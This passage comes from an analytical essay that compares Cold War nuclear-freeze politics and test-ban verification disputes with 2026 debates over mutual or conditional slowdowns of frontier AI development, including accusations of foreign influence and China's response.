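On 4 October 1982 Reagan told an audience in Ohio that the Freeze was inspired not by sincere people but "by some who want the weakening of America". When asked who they were, he said he had no Americans in mind. At a press conference on 11 November he said there was "plenty of evidence" of foreign involvement, some of it already in print, and that foreign agents had helped to instigate the big demonstration in New York that June. He added that most supporters were sincere, so in his account most campaigners were dupes and some were agents.

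At the White House briefing the next day, a reporter asked what evidence the president had "aside from the Reader's Digest". His spokesman listed several official reports. The Reagan Library's *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze 11/01/1982-12/31/1982* (1982), a folder of White House papers, includes a summary of that evening's television news, in which a correspondent had looked up the reports. They dealt with forgeries, expelled spies and the World Peace Council, and barely covered the American Freeze. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a member of the Senate intelligence committee, said the agencies had never given "the least suggestion" that Soviet influence was behind the Freeze.

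The Reader's Digest article was Barron's. He called the movement patriotic and sensible but said that the KGB had penetrated and manipulated it, and he relied partly on Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB officer who had defected in 1979. Levchenko knew a great deal about active measures, but he had served in Tokyo. Randall Forsberg, who had started the Freeze, found only three specific allegations against it in the article, and answered them in The Christian Science Monitor's *Reagan's remarks and a rebuttal*:

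- Barron noted that the Freeze held its founding conference a month after the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, mentioned a freeze in a speech. Forsberg replied that she had published the proposal in April 1980, almost a year before the speech, and that no Soviet official had ever endorsed a freeze as broad as hers.
- Two Soviet speakers attended the conference. The organisers had openly invited them to explain how Moscow might respond, and the pair were unenthusiastic. They wanted the United States to ratify the SALT II arms treaty instead.
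- One Freeze promoter had gone to the first meeting of the U.S. Peace Council, the American branch of the World Peace Council. He stayed for two hours, Forsberg said, to make sure that his own organisation was not involved.

Her second answer is the most telling. If the KGB had been running the conference, its guests would presumably have liked the proposal.

### What the investigators concluded

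Reagan may have had better evidence than he could discuss. The House Intelligence Committee had heard secret testimony in July, and released most of it late in the year as *Soviet active measures* (1982). Edward O'Malley, an assistant director of the FBI, testified that the KGB secretly passed money to the American Communist Party, and that party members had set up the U.S. Peace Council in 1979. KGB officers had recently told their contacts in the peace movement to report on meetings, help plan demonstrations and hand out leaflets. Both the party and the council had helped to plan the June rally. But O'Malley, who put attendance at 500,000, said he "would not attribute the large turnout" to them.

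Edward Boland, the committee's Democratic chairman, announced that the hearings had produced no evidence that the Soviets directed, managed or manipulated the Freeze. The Wall Street Journal disagreed on 20 December, in an editorial now in the Reagan Library's *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze 1983* (1983). It argued that nobody had ever credited communists with the size of the New York rally, but it worried that sincere protesters were "recklessly cavalier" about communist connections. The Journal had seen no banners at the rally about the Soviet occupation of Afghanistan, and suspected that communists had helped to turn the movement's attention from the Soviet build-up to Reagan's defence programmes. This was manipulation by the Journal's definition, though not by Boland's. The Journal wanted the movement to purge its communists, as American trade unions had done long before. The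 FBI partly supported the suspicion, reporting that the U.S. Peace Council had tried to turn the protest away from the Soviet Union and against the United States. But the missing banners do not show that the attempt succeeded, since American protesters had other reasons to concentrate on their own government.

The FBI gave its fullest assessment in March 1983, and the Michigan Daily (1983) carried an Associated Press account of it. The FBI said that Soviet efforts to exploit the peace issue had increased over two years, and that the KGB was collecting biographical details on activists to see whether it could recruit them. It also said that the U.S. Peace Council had "played an important role" in organising the rally. But the FBI did not believe that the Soviets had achieved a dominant role in the Freeze, or that they "directly control or manipulate" it.

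The FBI directly contradicted Reagan's claim in Ohio that people who wanted to weaken America had inspired the Freeze. His claim about the New York rally has some support, because people with Soviet connections did help to organise it. But their involvement doesn't explain why hundreds of thousands of people came, let alone why voters in state after state approved the Freeze that autumn.

### "A gift to China"

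The attacks on AI campaigners in September 2026 mostly concerned the effects of their plans. Leavy, who called Amodei's slowdown a gift to China, argues that a country can win at AI either by producing the open-weight models that everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first. He thinks the plan threatens both. It requires that someone can test a model before release and withdraw it afterwards, but nobody can withdraw a model the public has already downloaded. Chinese companies would meanwhile keep giving theirs away. Leavy's argument is about consequences, though his title sounds like an accusation of disloyalty. The evidence on America's lead is directly relevant to that argument.

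*Hey Dario* (2026), a Washington Free Beacon editorial, objected even to a slowdown that included China, saying that cooperation "would mean ceding the American edge". It also quoted David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, who thought the companies were slowing down to avoid lawsuits and please customers. It likened Amodei to J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb. In October 1945 Oppenheimer told President Truman he felt he had blood on his hands, and Truman later called him a "crybaby scientist". The comparison is awkward because the government withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance in 1954 over his communist associations and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb, although the board that examined him had found him loyal.

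A month earlier, the Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* had used an older phrase, "unilateral disarmament", against a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to stop construction of AI computing capacity in the United States. The phrase fits fairly well because the bill would not bind China, though it would also restrict related American exports. Trump came closer to the accusation of the 1980s when he wrote that only China was happy about the "conspiracy" against AI, but he did not say that China had organised it.

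### Is China behind the data-centre protests?

Officials and investors did make that claim about local opponents of data centres, many of whom worry about electricity bills and have no view on superintelligence. In May 2026 Doug Burgum, the interior secretary, said that some of the opposition was "foreign-sourced dark money". The fund manager Gavin Baker suspected a campaign funded by the Chinese Communist Party. Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee then claimed "strong evidence" that influence campaigns linked to China were partly responsible (Scott, 2026, *House Republicans Claim China Is Funding Grassroots Opposition To U.S. Data Centers*). Brumfiel (2026), in *The theory taking the rich by storm*, found that wealthy investors were naming opponents but could not connect them to China.

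The clearest evidence of covert activity came on 10 June, when OpenAI said in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) that it had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably based in China. The users in one group, described in OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026), wrote their instructions in Chinese, posed as Americans from various backgrounds and had ChatGPT produce posts against data centres for several social media platforms. According to Brumfiel, OpenAI thought that a private Chinese technology firm had probably run these accounts for provincial governments. OpenAI wants many more data centres, so it had no obvious reason to play the operation down.

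Somebody in China covertly imitated American opponents of data centres, probably for a government client. That was a real active measure, but it does not show that the posts persuaded anyone. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) reported that the campaigns did not appear to have been effective. The headline of Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026) suggests otherwise, but the story says only that the accounts had "sought to stir up" opposition.

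John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on China, also accused Chinese state media of trying to divide Americans over data centres, according to The Statesman's *How China-linked operators used ChatGPT to stir America's tech debates*. But he described their articles as overt, so readers could tell who had published them.

The claims about money are weaker. *China Spending Billions to Stop AI, Data Centers in U.S* (Bond, 2026) relies on the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank, which alleged that more than $2 billion had reached groups demanding bans on construction. But the institute traced the money to "foreign billionaires", not to the Chinese government. It also pointed to a network of non-profits financed by Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman who lives in Shanghai and has ties to the Chinese Communist Party. His network is perhaps the nearest modern equivalent of the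 U.S. Peace Council, but proving that its members are agents would still require evidence that Beijing directs him or them.

Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, reviewed all these claims. He dislikes the protesters' hostility to new building. He accepts that groups funded by Singham have campaigned against data centres and helped to block them in one or two places, but says that many angry residents were on their side. He also cites two polls of registered voters. In August 2025 they were evenly divided about having a data centre nearby, and by May 2026 they opposed one by 71 per cent to 21. The Chinese accounts were active during the winter between the polls, so the dates alone do not rule out an effect. But local news, social media and ordinary dislike of big buildings explain so large a change better than a few fake accounts do.

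None of this evidence concerns the campaigns for a pause. The operations that OpenAI exposed dealt with data centres and tariffs, and their posts about issues such as electricity bills are not evidence of who is behind a petition about superintelligence.

### How campaigners have replied

A movement that excludes suspects, as SANE did, answers the charge that it contains agents, but it also accepts that its accusers may vet its members, and they can always demand more vetting. Women Strike for Peace, an American group founded in 1961, did the opposite. When the House Un-American Activities Committee summoned members of the group in December 1962, its founder, Dagmar Wilson, cheerfully told the congressmen that she would not keep communists out. Supporters applauded the witnesses and gave them flowers, and newspapers made fun of the committee. Refusing to take the charge seriously worked very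 well at the hearings, although by then fear of domestic communism had faded and the committee had lost much of its power to frighten people.

Respectable allies also help campaigners answer this charge. In *How Deep a Freeze?* (1982), the veteran peace activist Lens credits church leaders, especially the Catholic bishops, with making it hard to call the movement pro-communist. Steve Bannon's signature may help protect the statement against superintelligence in a similar way, since few people suspect him of working for the Chinese government.

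Publishing a list of donors addresses secret funding, and would have been a good test for the Danish advertisements. But it does not help against manipulation, because dupes do not know they are being used. A group also cannot disclose fake accounts run by strangers who agree with it.

Criticising both powers is a stronger answer to the charge, because it gives a movement demands that the rival would not choose. The Freeze asked Moscow to stop building missiles, and some European campaigners supported dissidents in the Soviet bloc. Amodei combined his call for a slowdown with tighter chip controls, which Beijing objected to. But critics may overlook such demands. In a memo of 10 November 1982, the White House aide Morton Blackwell called anti-nuclear teach-ins on hundreds of campuses a "propaganda extravaganza" and said their solutions affected only American policy. Yet three of the main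 sponsor's five recommendations required the Soviet Union to take part. The memo and the recommendations are both in the Reagan Library folder *Nuclear Freeze (14 of 16)*.

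## Making restraint mutual: the Freeze and conditional AI slowdowns

According to premise 1, the rival would pull ahead if we slowed down. The simplest reply is to ask both sides to slow down, which can preserve the lead. Suppose again that the leader is L months ahead and runs at a fraction p of full pace for T months, but the rival now slows to a fraction q over the same period. Ignoring any copying, the lead at the end is L − (q − p)T. If both slow by the same proportion, q equals p and the lead stays at L, however long the slowdown lasts.

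The rival can still cheat on a mutual halt. If both countries agree to stop completely and the rival secretly continues at full pace, it gains a month for every month the other country takes to find out and start again. A country that was six months ahead would fall behind only if this took more than six months, but a country that was level with its rival would fall behind at once. How much that matters depends on the technology. A mutual halt therefore answers premise 1 only if somebody can also answer premise 2, which is why people who propose a halt soon add that it must be verifiable.

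### Forsberg's Call

Others had suggested a freeze before Randall Forsberg did. Sojourners, a Christian magazine, notes that in 1979 Mark Hatfield, a Republican senator from Oregon, introduced legislation to freeze nuclear weapons levels. That summer, according to Wittner, Forsberg wanted peace groups to unite behind both a freeze and an agreement not to intervene in other countries, but by December she had dropped the second aim.

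As Wittner tells it, she turned the peace groups' unilateral demand into a bilateral one for political more than strategic reasons. She told the groups, which included the Quakers' American Friends Service Committee, that with most Americans behind them they "could change the world". She and a colleague later drew up a plan, running to 1984, to win over the peace groups, then the big interest groups, then Middle America, and only then take the freeze into elections.

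Forsberg drafted her "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" that winter and published it with three peace organisations in April 1980. She asked both governments to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, along with the missiles and new aircraft meant mainly to carry them. The ban on testing would stop engineers from perfecting new designs, the ban on production would stop factories from stockpiling weapons, and the ban on deployment would keep finished weapons out of the field. A complete ban would also make violations easier to recognise, because any new missile would be a violation, whereas under a treaty with ceilings an inspector would have to work out whether a new missile was permitted.

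Forsberg conceded that each side could check some parts of a freeze far better than others. Satellites could count missile silos and submarines, but not warheads in a factory. A contributor to a Federation of American Scientists discussion added that inspectors could probably confirm that both sides had stopped making bomb material, but that either side could still build many warheads from the tens of tons it already had.

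She worried most about weapons that neither side had yet deployed. Both superpowers were working on "counterforce" weapons, accurate enough to destroy the other side's missiles in their silos. Feiveson, a Princeton arms-control specialist, called this competition reckless in Physics Today. The Soviet Union had deployed such missiles even though they might drive the United States to adopt a policy of launching its own on warning of an attack, under which a false alarm could start a war.

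This made parity important. In 1980 the Soviet Union had more and larger missiles, while the United States had more warheads, more bombers and better submarines. Neither would give up a clear overall lead by stopping, so the same terms could suit both. But another decade of building might end that parity and make a freeze unfair by 1990, and each side had reason to fear that the other would get the new weapons first.

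The Call was less strictly mutual in one passage, where Forsberg suggested that either government could begin with a modest step of its own, such as a three-month pause in nuclear tests, and extend it if the other followed. The conservative campaigner Phyllis Schlafly attacked this idea, asking how anyone could be gullible enough to fall for talk of unilateral steps and "good faith" after Soviet behaviour in Afghanistan and Poland. Her question about trust is fair, but a three-month pause requires very little trust, because it lapses if the other side doesn't respond.

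### Britain's unilateralists

CND, by contrast, had called for Britain to disarm unconditionally. This was less reckless than it sounds, because Britain owned a tiny share of the West's nuclear weapons. Scrapping them would not have let Moscow overtake the West, so premise 1 hardly applied. Many of CND's founders also hoped that Britain's example would discourage other countries from building a bomb. In the 1980s, however, CND also wanted Britain to refuse American cruise missiles, which were NATO's answer to the SS-20s. Premise 1 was a much stronger objection to that demand.

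The most famous British objection to unilateral nuclear disarmament was that it would weaken Britain in negotiations. In 1957 Aneurin Bevan, a hero of the Labour left, told his party that giving up the hydrogen bomb would send a British foreign secretary "naked into the conference chamber". Labour adopted unilateralism in 1960, dropped it the next year, and had returned to it by the 1983 election, which it lost badly. A split in the party and the Falklands War probably did more to cause that defeat, but no American politician would have wanted to copy the policy.

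### The objections to a mutual freeze

Forsberg's version was much easier for politicians to support. Hatfield and Edward Kennedy, the Democratic senator from Massachusetts, introduced a joint resolution on 10 March 1982. The Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982), a hostile report from a conservative think tank, quotes the resolution alongside the Call. Forsberg had written that the two countries should adopt a freeze, whereas the senators wanted them to "decide when and how to achieve a mutual and verifiable freeze" and then to pursue large reductions. The new wording protected supporters from the charge of trusting Moscow, because without verification there would be no freeze. It also left all the difficult questions to negotiators. In June Clement Zablocki of Wisconsin and Jonathan Bingham of New York introduced a similar House resolution that tied the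 freeze to Reagan's own arms talks and to approval of the SALT II treaty.

One serious objection was that, even if both sides stopped, a freeze would make Soviet advantages permanent. The Heritage Foundation argued that a halt would preserve the results of a one-sided buildup, since the United States had deployed three new or significantly upgraded strategic missiles since 1971 and the Soviet Union at least nineteen. Schlafly added that the United States had cancelled its B-1 bomber while Moscow was building 30 Backfires a year. But the number of missile types is a poor measure of overall strength, since the number of American strategic warheads had more than doubled in the same decade.

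The age of American weapons was a better argument against the freeze than their numbers. American bombers were old, and a strict freeze would have stopped the air force from replacing them with better ones. Forsberg had partly allowed for this by letting either side replace a worn-out submarine if it added no missile tubes. But she wanted to stop improvements, and an air force that expects enemy defences to improve will want more than a new copy of an old bomber. Supporters could answer that the freeze would also cover new Soviet missiles, though it would not cover Soviet air defences.

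Reagan focused on bargaining when he criticized the freeze in his speech to evangelicals in Florida on 8 March 1983. He said he would agree to a freeze "if only we could freeze the Soviets' global desires", and called a freeze at current levels "a very dangerous fraud". He also argued that an honest freeze would require long negotiations over which weapons to count and how to check them, and that these would displace the existing talks on deep cuts. He was probably right about this. The freeze's supporters had not yet had to negotiate one, which is largely why it looked simpler than arms control.

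His claim that a freeze would remove any Soviet incentive to negotiate was weaker. A freeze would have stopped the MX, the Trident II and the new cruise missiles, all of which worried Moscow, and the United States could still have threatened to resume building them. Supporters also distrusted building weapons in order to trade them away. American officials had continued the long-range cruise missile program in the early 1970s partly as a bargaining chip, and by 1983 the air force was deploying the missile.

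The SS-20s were the hardest problem. A freeze would have stopped Moscow from adding to them (it eventually had more than 400 launchers), but the 300 or so already in place would have stayed, and NATO's new missiles would never have arrived. In November 1981 Reagan had offered to cancel those missiles if Moscow scrapped its SS-20s and older missiles of similar range. Under a freeze he would have cancelled them in return for only a halt to further Soviet deployment. Supporters of the freeze replied, correctly, that American submarines and bombers could already hit the same targets. But many European governments wanted missiles on land because they doubted that an American president would use the submarines and bombers on their behalf.

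In 1987 Washington and Moscow agreed to scrap the missiles on both sides. Warrior Maven, a defence website, concludes that a freeze would have ruled out this treaty. Nobody can be that certain, since Moscow rejected Reagan's offer for years and accepted it only under a new leader. But Moscow seems unlikely to have given up hundreds of missiles without getting something comparable in return.

### The votes

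Supporters lost the first House vote on 5 August 1982, when members voted 204 to 202 to replace the Zablocki-Bingham text with one that the administration favoured, under which the two sides would cut their arsenals to equal levels before freezing them. The Democrats gained 26 seats in November, and the House took up the freeze again in March 1983. The debate went badly for the sponsors at first. By Warrior Maven's account, they could not say which parts of a B-52 bomber the freeze would cover, and came back with a fifty-page paper explaining why the air force could replace the engines but not the wings. The source is partisan, but somebody would eventually have had to settle such questions.

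The sponsors accepted amendments to win over doubters. The most important, from the Georgia Democrat Elliott Levitas, said that a freeze would lapse if reductions did not follow within a reasonable period. Members who preferred Reagan's approach could now vote for the resolution and say they had voted for reductions. The resolution passed on 4 May by 278 to 149, and both sides claimed victory.

The final freeze resolution did not stop any American weapon while the talks went on. Three weeks later the House voted 239 to 186 to release money for the MX, with the support of many members who had voted for the freeze. On 31 October the Senate voted 58 to 40 to set the freeze aside. A mutual condition makes restraint safer, but it also makes restraint easier to support, because nobody has to give up anything until the rival agrees.

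### The terms of the AI proposals

Most campaigners on AI have adopted Forsberg's basic design. They differ over who would have to act, on what condition, and who would check.

| Proposal | Who must stop or slow | On what condition | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forsberg's Call, 1980 | The United States and the Soviet Union | Each stops if the other does | Each side's satellites, with further measures to agree |
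| PauseAI | Every country, including China | An international treaty | A new international agency |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Everybody | The ban lasts until scientists and the public are satisfied | No answer given |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Nobody yet | A slowdown only if it becomes necessary | Tools that somebody still has to build |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Companies in democracies, then China if possible | Only as far as the American lead allows | Evaluators inside the companies; no settled answer for China |
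| Amodei, November 2026 | Frontier companies, under American law | Chip controls on China stay in place | Outside auditors and evaluators inside the companies |

PauseAI's terms are the closest to Forsberg's. *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imaginary argument on Astral Codex Ten between a supporter and an opponent of a pause, quotes the group as asking primarily for "an international pause, enforced by a treaty", which China would also have to sign. The supporter explains that both countries would stop or slow the training of new models but could keep running existing ones. He also suggests that the two governments agree in advance on a red line that would start the pause and green lines that would end it. Forsberg did not need a trigger because she wanted the freeze to start immediately.

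The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the best-known advocate of a halt, sets similar conditions. He wants enough major powers to say they are willing to stop that no country would fall behind by stopping, and the research institute he co-founded has drafted an international agreement. The blog Continuations makes an economic case for a coordinated slowdown. Its author thinks businesses will need years to absorb what current models can do, so AI companies would save a great deal of money and lose little if they all slowed together.

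The superintelligence statement is much vaguer. It is about thirty words long and mentions no country, treaty or inspector. Its brevity helped attract signatories who agree on little else, as the simplicity of the Freeze had done. But an American government could satisfy the statement, within its own jurisdiction, by banning superintelligence unilaterally. Few signatories can have intended that, though the text allows it, so it is reasonable for opponents to raise the question of China.

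Premise 1 has the least force against the employees' letter of July 2026, which asked only for the tools to slow down. America would lose nothing to China by having those tools. Like the senators who wanted to decide when and how to freeze, the employees left the decision to slow down for later. According to Willison, the signatories, who included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were worried about intense competition while AI was speeding up AI research. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, strongly endorses the request and would go somewhat further.

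### From a voluntary slowdown to a law

Amodei went further in a September essay. He called for companies to take enough time to make each model safe and for outsiders to confirm that they had. He did not propose a halt, but he thought even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster.

His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that they can watch how it trains its models as well as test the finished ones. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever its competitors did. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments because some agreements between competitors would be legally difficult. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate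 with authoritarian ones, mainly China.

Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replies that bank supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties. He thinks nobody should rely on the AI industry to restrain itself, and points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's IPO. The objection is a good one, and it applies abroad too, because Beijing could not rely on a promise that Washington cannot enforce on an American company.

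The November essay partly meets it. Amodei now wants legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, create a general power to control the pace of frontier AI development, and set a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Under the speed limit, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. In early December the leading Chinese open model was 93 days behind the American ones, so a single 90-day wait could use up almost all of that lead if China neither waited nor copied. The actual loss would be smaller, because the company's staff and older models could keep working during the wait, but it would recur with each big advance.

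*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei supports three bills to tighten controls on chips. He answers the China objection by arguing that America has other ways to hold China back, and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. In terms of the formula, he wants Washington to force q down so that American companies can choose to lower p.

### Beijing's reply

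China officially responded on 14 September, two days after the first essay. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) reports that Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said fearmongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only hamper global AI governance, and called for open and inclusive development. He did not say whether China would consider slowing down. Stan attributed a harsher statement, about American "technological hegemony", to the commerce ministry, but both Xinhua and the Associated Press report by Castillo and Chan (2026), *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, say the response came from the foreign ministry.

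State newspapers were blunter. The Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) counted twelve references to China in the essay and quoted Amodei's hope that his measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told the newspaper that Amodei was contradicting himself by asking for China's cooperation while trying to slow it down. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University observed that Chinese open models were competing with Anthropic's.

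Another Chinese commentator, Ma Jihua, predicted that no company would slow down. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," he said in Qi (2026), *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*. Many American critics of a deal with China would say the same about Beijing. Ma's suspicion has some basis in the text, since Amodei wants Chinese companies to slow more than American ones.

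### Can restraint and containment go together?

Chip controls may lengthen the American lead, which by Amodei's rule would allow more caution at home. Amodei's first two steps don't need Beijing's consent. Xiang's complaint is more serious for the third step, which does need it, because China would have to help preserve a lead that Washington had enlarged at China's expense.

Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, points out that Altman, Anthropic executives and the employees had all talked about slowing down in June and July. Chinese media reported this, but it drew no official statements. Amodei's essay drew them within days, and the attacks on it overwhelmingly concerned what it said about China, with little about pacing. This fits Zhuang's explanation that if somebody combines a policy proposal with an attack on the Chinese Communist Party, the party will respond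 to the attack. It is only a rough test, because the essay was also more ambitious and received far more attention.

Zhuang found more scepticism than rejection outside the government. Many Chinese commentators doubted Amodei's motives or thought his plan impractical, as American ones did. Some influential people in Chinese AI policy said privately that they were increasingly worried about the most advanced systems and interested in pacing as one response. Castillo and Chan report that the head of China's Ministry of State Security had also called for faster work on a system to manage AI security risks. This suggests that Beijing objects more to the terms than to discussing pacing, though none of it amounts to an offer.

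In December 1979 NATO combined pressure with an offer by deciding to deploy new missiles in Europe and, at the same time, to negotiate about them. Reagan later told Moscow exactly what it could do to get rid of them. Amodei, by contrast, would not lift chip controls in exchange for cooperation. He wants the United States to pursue coordination on safety while "holding the line on export controls". That may be sensible as containment, but it is poor bargaining because China would face the same restrictions whether it cooperated or not.

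Washington could offer to relax its chip export controls in exchange for an AI slowdown. The Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes American policy as caught between a transactional approach to China and strict enforcement, with a muddled middle path more likely than either. Access to chips would give Beijing a reason to agree, but also the means to catch up if the agreement broke down, so the United States would need to release the chips gradually or in a form it could monitor.

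Whether China's weaker position makes it more willing to stop depends on what its leaders expect. The supporter in the Astral Codex Ten dialogue says China has more reason to pause because it is losing. That is plausible if Chinese leaders think the gap will grow. If they think they will catch up within a year or two, a halt would keep them in second place. Tighter controls might convince them that the gap will grow, which is the best argument for offering containment and restraint together. But they might instead conclude that Washington wants a lead whatever they sign.

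### Did anybody propose a unilateral pause?

In the same dialogue, the supporter keeps saying he wants an agreement with China, and the opponent keeps replying that America cannot pause alone. The joke partly reflects how opponents of restraint have argued. Qi reports that three days after Amodei's September essay, House Speaker Mike Johnson said the United States could not have a moratorium on AI without losing its edge to China. Amodei had explicitly said he did not want a moratorium. Similarly, in 1982 the Heritage Foundation, which opposed the Freeze, argued that the moral views of pro-freeze clergymen required unilateral nuclear disarmament, although the ballot resolutions asked for a mutual halt.

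The supporter says that "almost nobody" wants a unilateral pause and challenges his opponent to name someone who does. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill against new AI computing capacity is a reasonable answer, since it would not bind China. Amodei's second step is a partial answer, because it is mutual among companies in democracies but unilateral with respect to China, which is why he limits it to the length of the democracies' lead. Critics can fairly question both proposals, but it is unfair to treat PauseAI's treaty as if it were the same thing.

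Some supporters of a mutual halt also want their own side to move first. David Krueger, an AI researcher who spoke at recent protests for a pause, proposes that company leaders agree to a conditional pause, followed by the United States and China, and then everyone else. He focuses on the United States because he thinks China has shown more interest in slowing down and regulating. The case for moving first is weaker for a single company. Amodei's firm has argued that a pause by one laboratory would change which laboratory led without starting the wider deliberation that is missing.

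In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a careful way for the United States to move first. Under his plan, it would announce a small concession, carry it out on schedule, and invite Moscow to respond in kind. It would take larger steps only if Moscow did so, and would never make a concession that left it unable to retaliate. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Scientists' Declaration on the Nuclear Arms Race*, from the late 1970s, similarly recommended that the United States announce a halt to underground tests, provided that the Soviet Union followed "within a reasonable time".

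How long the first mover can reasonably wait for the other side to respond depends on how quickly it would lose ground. The United States had thousands of warheads in reserve, so it could have stopped testing for a year without much danger. An American AI company with a three-month lead could slow down for a few weeks while it waited for an answer from China, then resume at full pace with most of its lead intact.

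## Could Moscow test in secret? The verification dispute over the test ban

Governments and scientists examined premise 2, that the rival would cheat, in depth when they argued over a ban on nuclear tests. Explosions in the air or the sea were fairly easy to detect because they spread radioactive debris or sound over great distances. Underground explosions were harder to detect. In September 1957 American scientists set off a bomb called Rainier inside a mesa in Nevada. It had a yield of 1.7 kilotons, equal to the energy of 1,700 tons of TNT, and none of its radioactivity escaped. A government could now try to hide a test underground, and its rival would have to detect it from the shaking of the ground.

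### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

Underground explosions and earthquakes both send out seismic waves. The fastest are P-waves, which travel through the Earth's deep interior much as sound travels through air. If several stations record the same P-wave, seismologists can use the arrival times to work out where it started. Wind, ocean waves and rush-hour traffic also shake the ground slightly, and a weak enough signal disappears into this noise.

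Detecting a seismic event is easier than telling whether it was an explosion or an earthquake. In 1958 scientists relied on a single method, which was to check whether the ground first moved up or down. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the ground should first move up at every station. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, so the ground should first move down at some stations. The method worked badly in practice. Richards and Zavales (1996) explain in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (a comprehensive test ban treaty) that P-waves, the first seismic waves to arrive, often emerge so gradually from the noise that nobody can tell which way the ground moved first.

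In the 1960s, too late for the early negotiations, seismologists found a much better way to tell explosions from earthquakes. Earthquakes produce stronger surface waves than explosions with equally strong P-waves, on average more than six times as strong in Nevada. Depth and location also help to rule out explosions. In *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, noted that over 90 per cent of seismic events in the Soviet Union were too deep to be explosions or were in implausible places.

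All these methods become less certain as yields fall. A small explosion may produce surface waves too weak to measure, and it is easier to confuse with an earthquake because small earthquakes are more common than large ones. About ten earthquakes a day produce waves comparable to Rainier's. Mining companies also set off chemical explosions, which can look much like small nuclear ones.

### The Conference of Experts

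President Eisenhower wanted scientists to agree on a monitoring system before diplomats discussed a ban. Khrushchev objected that a ban was a political matter, but gave way, and the Conference of Experts opened in Geneva on 1 July 1958. The experts had data from only one underground nuclear explosion, Rainier, and those data were in dispute. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which opposed a ban, had announced that no station more than 250 miles away had detected Rainier. After scientists protested, it changed the figure to about 2,300 miles.

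Yevgeny Fedorov, who led the Soviet delegation, proposed 100 to 110 control posts and the use of existing earthquake stations to detect underground tests. Western scientists replied that the host country could switch a few wires at a station and make an upward movement look like a downward one. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 per cent of events of one kiloton or more would require about 650 stations. Sir William Penney, head of the British delegation, suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships, which he thought could identify 90 per cent of events of five kilotons or more. Both sides accepted a version of this plan in August.

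The plan left between 20 and 100 earthquakes a year that nobody could distinguish from a 5-kiloton explosion. To tell them apart, inspectors would have to visit the site and might have to search 40 to 80 square miles each time, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*. The Western delegates wanted every suspicious event to lead automatically to an on-site inspection. The Soviet delegates wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member. The experts left that question to the diplomats, who began negotiating on 31 October.

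### New data and two ways to read them

By then the United States had carried out Hardtack II, a test series that included several underground explosions. On 5 January 1959 the chief American negotiator told his Soviet counterpart that the results were discouraging. The explosions had produced weaker signals than expected, so many more earthquakes could be mistaken for explosions of a given size. Penney's system would identify 90 per cent of events only above about 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, an air force seismologist, told Congress that in the Soviet Union and China alone, 100 to 500 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from a 5-kiloton explosion. By the early 1970s seismologists knew that the true number was about zero.

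The Soviet delegation suspected a trick. It did not know that, at a meeting where senior American officials discussed the new data, one participant had argued that the United States would be in a "far better public relations position" if the talks failed over controls instead of over the link to wider disarmament. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records the remark but doesn't show that anybody distorted the data.

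Seismologists from both countries argued about the results in Geneva in late 1959. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* describes how they disagreed over instruments, statistics and which readings to trust. They measured explosions by magnitude, a scale on which each extra unit means waves ten times as large. The Americans used all their readings and calculated a magnitude of 3.65 for a one-kiloton explosion. The Soviet scientists left out readings they considered unreliable and got 4.2. The difference mattered because the Americans estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year were at least as strong as a one-kiloton test, while the Soviets estimated only 3,000.

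Barth found no evidence that either delegation was arguing in bad faith, but every scientist's position matched his nationality. In 1981 a seismologist put the magnitude of a one-kiloton test in Nevada at 3.92, almost exactly halfway between the two delegations' estimates. Later studies put the magnitude of a test that size at the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, at 4.45, higher than even the Soviet delegation had claimed. The cold, solid rock there transmits seismic waves much better than the hot rock beneath Nevada.

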